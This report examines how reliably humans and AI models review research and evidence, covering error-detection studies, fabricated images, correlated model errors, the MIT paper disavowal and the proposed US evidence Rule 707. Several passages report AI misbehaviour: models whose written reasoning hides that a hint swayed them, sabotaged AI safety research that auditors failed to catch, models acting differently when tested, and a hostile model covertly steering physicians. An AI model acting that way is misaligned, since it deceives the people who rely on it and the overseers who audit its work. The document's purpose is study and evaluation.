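Models can also mistake work that looks rigorous for work that is rigorous. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one design flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. It asked models which version was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 picked the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When models chose the flawed design, they often did so because it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information it should have withheld, reasoning that the design disclosed the leak.

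These scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, and human checkers considered only about 86% of the pairs valid. But the task was easier than real review in one respect, because a model could compare the two versions and see where they differed.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 29 known natural errors in equations or proofs, taken from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half on its own, and Google's tool, which uses more computation, found 89.7%. These results are encouraging, but someone had already found every one of these errors, so the set leaves out those that are hardest to spot.

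### People and AI systems on the same papers

The BMJ reviewers' three out of nine is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 71 out of 100, because they read different papers with different errors. *PRISM* (2026) made a fairer comparison, using human and AI reviews of the same papers and pooling the critical flaws they identified. Human reviews contained 31% of the pooled flaws, and the best AI system's reviews contained 64%. Both figures overestimate the share of critical flaws that reviewers find, because the pool excludes flaws that everyone missed.

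Making more criticisms is less useful if many of them are wrong or trivial. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They considered 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and backed by evidence. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine, so the human reviews had more room for minor points.

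People and AI systems notice different things. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human raised, about the same as a second human did (26%). In a small comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found one of the four errors in statistics or presentation that a human expert had found, and three that the expert had missed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when a large AI conference tried AI reviews alongside human ones, 49% of survey respondents agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Using both should therefore catch more errors than using either alone, though adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors.

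### Deliberate fabrication

Reviewers do worse when someone is trying to deceive them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers in *BadScientist* (2025) accepted up to 82% of wholly fabricated papers in some configurations. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research from sound research.

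Images used to be harder to fake than text, but that is changing. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 52 genuine images from published studies and used an OpenAI image model to make an altered version of each that appeared to show a different result. The images showed either western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains, or tumours from animal experiments. Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers familiar with such images, judged which were genuine.

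The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time. They called 38.5% of both the forgeries and the genuine images fake. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, so their verdicts are no evidence of whether an image is forged. The best of three commercial detectors gave a forgery a higher score than a genuine image 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Luo and colleagues consider this too unreliable for routine use. They tested only two kinds of image. Because they also discarded failed forgeries, the results show how well reviewers detect successful forgeries but can't show how often an attempt succeeds.

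Radiologists did better with chest X-rays, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms; their detection rate was only a little higher. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, they identified 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and called 7.6% of the real ones fake. They were thus about six times as likely to call a synthetic X-ray fake as a real one.

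### How often reviewers raise false alarms

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three openly available models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost every article. A quick manual check found that some of the alleged errors were not errors, some were plausible, and some were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point.

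Better systems raise fewer false complaints. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 errors that an AI checker reported in published AI papers. The same checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their twelve systems on unaltered papers, and for most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false. AI models and automated tools made these judgements, which could also be wrong.

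But a paper can contain a real mistake and still reach a true conclusion. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Small mistakes are so common that a reviewer who reports many of them will usually be right. An editor who rejected every paper with a real mistake could reject nearly every paper, though false conclusions are presumably much rarer than small mistakes.

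The choice of model can also decide which papers pass. CONSORT is a standard checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients and how many dropped out. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) asked three models to score the same 20 published trials on 37 points. ChatGPT-4o gave an average score of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. A journal that required a score of 90% would have accepted five of the trials with ChatGPT-4o and none with either of the other models.

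No human scored these trials, so the study can't show which model was right. The models agreed almost completely on whether a report described its background and aims. They disagreed most about whether a report explained why the trial had ended or stopped. Part of that disagreement may come from the scoring rules, which gave no points for items that didn't apply to a trial.

### Screening, then testing more closely

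When false conclusions are rare, even a fairly good reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of conclusions are false, and that a reviewer catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 conclusions, the reviewer would flag 160 of the 200 false ones and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. Of the 1,140 flagged conclusions, 14% would be false, so rejecting everything flagged would throw out about six sound conclusions for every false one.

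If half the conclusions were false, as in many tests of reviewers, the same reviewer's flags would be correct much more often, 89% of the time. Results from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how often flags are correct in a journal or hospital where most conclusions are sound.

A flag is still useful for deciding what to examine next. A flagged conclusion has a 14% chance of being false, compared with 2% before review and about 0.5% for an unflagged conclusion. Suppose the flagged conclusions then go through a closer test, which catches 90% of false conclusions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table compares this two-step process with some alternatives.

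| Procedure for 10,000 conclusions | False conclusions caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of flagged conclusions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by the reviewer | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Screening that catches every false conclusion | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| Screening with 1% false alarms | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| Closer test of everything | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Screening by the reviewer, then closer test of what was flagged | 144 | 49 | 75% |

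Cutting false alarms to 1% makes a flag much more likely to be correct, while catching every false conclusion barely changes that likelihood. Benchmarks that count only the errors a system catches therefore leave out the false alarm rate, which matters most to someone deciding whether to act on a flag.

Screening first also reduces the number of closer tests from 10,000 to 1,140, but 56 false conclusions get through, including 40 that never reach the closer test. A closer test can clear a sound conclusion but can't catch a false one that the screening missed, so it makes sense to screen fairly aggressively, up to the number of closer tests that reviewers can run.

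These figures assume that the two steps make their mistakes independently. If the closer test wrongly confirmed half of the 980 false alarms, only 23% of the conclusions it flagged would be false. This could easily happen if the second reviewer reads the same text as the first and mistakes the same unusual but valid step for an error.

A closer test is therefore more useful if it uses evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the original, uncropped images with every submission. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an audit of AI-run research for hidden failures of method, using a balanced set of sound and flawed cases. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. With records of how the AI systems had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

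## Whether checks on human experts work for AI

An institution that doubts a human researcher's conclusion can question the researcher, ask for the data and impose penalties. An AI system has no career to lose and may have been replaced by the time anyone complains. But reviewers can test it in ways no person would put up with. A case at MIT shows checks on a human researcher working fairly well.

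### How MIT disowned a paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a large American company that had given its scientists an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study*, the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it. He submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, and Nature wrote about it. Two MIT economists, David Autor and the recent Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, championed it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*.

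A novice judging the paper by its source would have had very strong reasons to trust it. But by Goldman's condition, an endorsement is evidence only to the extent that the endorser would have noticed a mistake. An economist can tell from a paper whether the statistics make sense, but not whether the laboratory records behind them are real.

The doubts came from a computer scientist who knew materials science. The Wall Street Journal reports that in January 2025 he asked Acemoglu and Autor, who are economists, how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of had gained so much from it. They couldn't resolve his questions and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

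On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a joint statement and asked people to stop relying on the findings. But student privacy laws and MIT policy barred the university from disclosing the outcome of the review. MIT mentioned "misconduct" without saying what anyone had done, so readers never learned what was wrong with the data.

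MIT couldn't withdraw the paper itself, because only an author can ask arXiv, the site that hosted it, to withdraw a paper. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to do so, and when he had not, it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. By then he was no longer at MIT, and the paper had been circulating for six months.

Outsiders therefore had to take the disavowal on trust, as they had the endorsement. The disavowal deserves more trust, because MIT had investigated and making the statement embarrassed it. Still, the review took over three months for one paper by one student.

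### What carries over to AI

MIT had a person to question and, if necessary, to discipline. With an AI system, any penalty falls on whoever built it or passed on its conclusion. That gives users a reason to check, but a user who can't tell whether the answer is right won't find the error by being afraid of it. Penalties are an imperfect check on people too. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and prosecutors charged someone on the strength of it. The informant was eventually sentenced for obstruction of justice, but nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake. (Nobody has established whether generative AI produced it.)

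Sources of bias are also harder to check for in a model than in a human expert. A patient can find out whether a drug company pays a doctor. A model's training may have rewarded it for pleasing people, and its operator may have told it what to argue. Hardly any of the physicians who worked with the hostile model suspected that it was steering them. However, the effect of hidden instructions is easier to remove than that of a hidden payment, because a reviewer who can run the same model without the operator's instructions can ask it the question again.

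A more practical difference is that AI systems can produce papers much faster than human experts. First Proof used 30 mathematicians to referee 39 submissions. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in one day would have needed more than 550 referees. A human expert would take decades to write that many papers, so reviewers would have time to keep up.

Because human effort is limited, polish was weak evidence of quality in human work. Someone who had taken care over the prose and references had probably taken some care over the rest. First Proof's referees found that reviewers can't make this inference about AI output.

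A model's track record applies to a particular version of the model, whereas a surgeon who operated well last year is still the same surgeon. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released under the same name, the newer one's claims were markedly less accurate. Old records can also understate current ability, since the best forecasting bots went from far behind professional forecasters to level with them in about a year. A reviewer who relies on a model's record needs to know which version, instructions and tools produced it.

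Reviewers also usually assume that the reasons an expert gives are the ones the expert actually had, which isn't always true of people. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

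Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on AI models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1, both now old models. In the other cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had worked out the answer itself.

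Neither people nor models can be relied on to report what influenced them. But Chen and colleagues could compare the same model's answers with and without the hint. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position had influenced shoppers as a group, because they couldn't have one shopper make the same choice afresh with the stockings rearranged.

### Tests that no human expert would sit through

The simplest of these tests is to ask the same question again. A human expert remembers the first answer and may feel bound to defend it, but a model in a new conversation usually has no record of it. If the model's answer changes, the reviewer knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

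Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose guesses, but not errors it makes consistently. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It always answers 800 correctly, guesses at random on 100, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the last 100. On one attempt, it gets about 825 right. A reviewer who asks everything three times and keeps only the answers that never change will discard about 94 of the guesses but keep all 100 consistent errors. Accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 82.5% to about 88%, and more repetition would hardly improve it.

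A reviewer can find some of the rest by altering the inputs. One test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the name of the person who proposed an answer, and see whether the conclusion changes. Another is to change something that should matter. If a model gives a scan as its reason for recommending surgery, but still recommends surgery when the scan is normal, the scan wasn't the reason. The reviewer doesn't need to know the right answer for either test, but must know which details should matter.

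Where the right answers are known, a reviewer can also ask an AI system far more questions than a human expert would answer, or could answer without tiring. Cooke's method scores human experts on perhaps 20 questions. If an expert gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. One public leaderboard gives every model 12,032 questions, which reduces the margin at the same score to about 0.7 points.

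The relevance of a precise score depends on the test questions. A model may have seen some of them in training, or may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The larger problem is that people consult experts mostly about questions nobody has answered yet, and a score on settled questions may not predict accuracy on those.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The usual remedy for one expert's mistakes is a second opinion. How much it helps depends on whether the second reviewer misses different errors from the first. Take three reviewers who each miss 60% of errors, which is better than the BMJ's reviewers managed. If they miss errors independently of one another, the chance that all three miss a given error is

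0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

so together they miss about 22%. If all three miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing and the team still misses 60%.

Most real teams are probably somewhere in between. Suppose every reviewer of a certain kind misses the same 40% of errors, and each independently misses a third of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 60% of all errors.

| How the reviewers' misses overlap | Errors missed by one | By all three | By all of ten |
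|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all beyond chance | 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 40% of errors invisible to everyone | 60% | 42% | 40% |
| Completely | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With the invisible errors, three reviewers are considerably better than one, but adding seven more barely helps. Each reviewer's own score does not show this, because it is 60% in every row.

There is now a fair amount of evidence that AI models' mistakes overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

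| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more than chance would predict. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Buying from different companies does not fully solve this problem. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for which company made each model. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so this is no reason to prefer weak ones, but a second strong model offers less protection than you would expect from its score.

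Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge model, which is right on 80%, marks any answer that matches its own as correct. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, as they would by chance with four options, the judge would mark 55% + 5% = 60% correct, which happens to be the true score. If they match 60% of the time, the judge marks 55% + 9% = 64% correct. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Shared mistakes are enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks like favouritism.

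These figures don't show that AI models are worse than people in this respect. Students who get the same exam question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options attract almost anyone. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, but creative tasks have no wrong answers to compare.

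*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, whereas fifteen independent models that were each right only half the time would all be wrong on about one question in 33,000. A reviewer without an answer key doesn't know which model is best, and so might still prefer the vote to a model picked at random, but shouldn't treat a large majority as near-certainty.

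Occasionally, models agree on an answer marked wrong because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in an earlier comparison had missed. On one question, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes this to flaws in the test. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to recheck a question, even when it doesn't justify accepting their answer.

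In the MIT case, the useful second opinion came from outside economics. The equivalent for AI is probably something that works differently from a language model, such as a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or a person with relevant experience.

### The legal test for experts

American courts have had to make rules for judging experts. Jurors can't redo an expert's work, so a judge, who usually isn't an expert either, first decides whether they should hear the testimony. The Supreme Court set out criteria for federal judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It told them to consider factors that don't depend on how well the expert speaks: whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely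 the field accepts it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

Rule 702 already applies to AI when an expert relies on it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a recent case, with millions of dollars at stake, in which an expert used ChatGPT to help with his report. The rule doesn't clearly apply when there is no expert. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. That witness offers no expert opinion for the rule to cover, although the machine's output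 serves the same purpose.

The committee has proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output. The May 2026 revision compares with the existing rule as follows.

| | Human expert (Rule 702) | AI output without an expert witness (draft Rule 707) |
|---|---|---|
| What the party must show | Helpful, sufficient data, reliable method, reliably applied | The same four things |
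| Who explains the method | The expert | Ordinarily an expert; in exceptional cases, other proof such as validation tests |
| If nobody can explain the result | Experts who rely on experience must say how it supports the conclusion | Judges should usually exclude it, unless an expert describes the training and studies show a low error rate |
| Questioning at trial | The other side can cross-examine | There may be nobody to cross-examine |
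| Advance notice | Separate procedural rules | Part of the rule |

The rule is still a draft and may remain one. Of the 59 written comments the committee received on the first version, three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May the committee put off a decision so that AI specialists and trial lawyers could discuss the revised text in the autumn. According to Brinsa, it met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a committee there expected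 to have the text of its rules on AI evidence and deepfakes ready in November.

### New checks, or the old ones applied strictly

Opponents of Rule 707 mostly think that judges already have the powers they need. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department told the committee that judges can require an expert under the existing rules, and that parties have not yet started offering AI evidence without one. A witness whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published thought it unlikely that a lawyer would risk doing so. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association calls the proposal redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

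Others fear that the rule would make things worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters similarly worried that explaining how to get AI output admitted without an expert would encourage people to try.

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, replied to that worry that "the status quo already allows this," in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, disputed the claim that the problem is hypothetical, telling the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She gave the example of software that copies a phone's contents. The copy itself may need no expert, but if someone feeds it to an AI tool that infers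 the owner's key contacts, the result is an opinion. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule for the same reason, that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

Nobody has counted how often this happens, and a count might be hard to interpret. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who replied had seen anyone challenge evidence as a deepfake. That could mean deepfakes are rare in federal court or that people seldom notice them.

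The two sides disagree less about standards than about whether the standards already apply. Both want AI evidence to be reliable in the sense of Rule 702, and the main text of the new rule repeats the old one almost word for word. This supports the view that the old checks are enough. So does the MIT case, where an ordinary question about whether the laboratory was plausible discredited the paper. Simply asking whether the references existed would have exposed the fabricated ones that Topaz and colleagues found.

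The old checks depend on people applying them strictly, and people often don't. The committee amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had been leaving its reliability requirements for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them. Publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers with fabricated references. If people skip checks when experts produce a few papers a year, they will not apply them more often when AI systems produce hundreds in a day.

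Some existing checks can also be formally met without serving their purpose. Under Daubert, judges consider whether others have reviewed the method. A party could truthfully report that five AI models had examined an analysis and found nothing wrong with it. Five such reviews from people in different laboratories would be fairly good evidence, but five from models that miss mostly the same errors could be little better than one. A judge would need measurements like those of Kim and colleagues to know whether the models' errors overlap this much. Courts can keep the standard, but applying it to AI reviews takes a kind of evidence they have rarely needed for people.

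Cross-examination is harder to replace. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The committee's draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable.

A better substitute might be to let the other side test the system. Its lawyers could rerun the analysis, change one fact to see whether the conclusion changes, or try the system on old cases with known outcomes. A human witness would not submit to such tests, and they could expose a dependence on irrelevant details that questioning would miss. But they work only if the other side has access to the same version of the system, with the same settings. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether opponents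 and independent evaluators have such access, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. When an expert relies on AI, a judge could already ask for both under Rule 702, since it is hard to show that a method is reliable while preventing anyone else from trying it.
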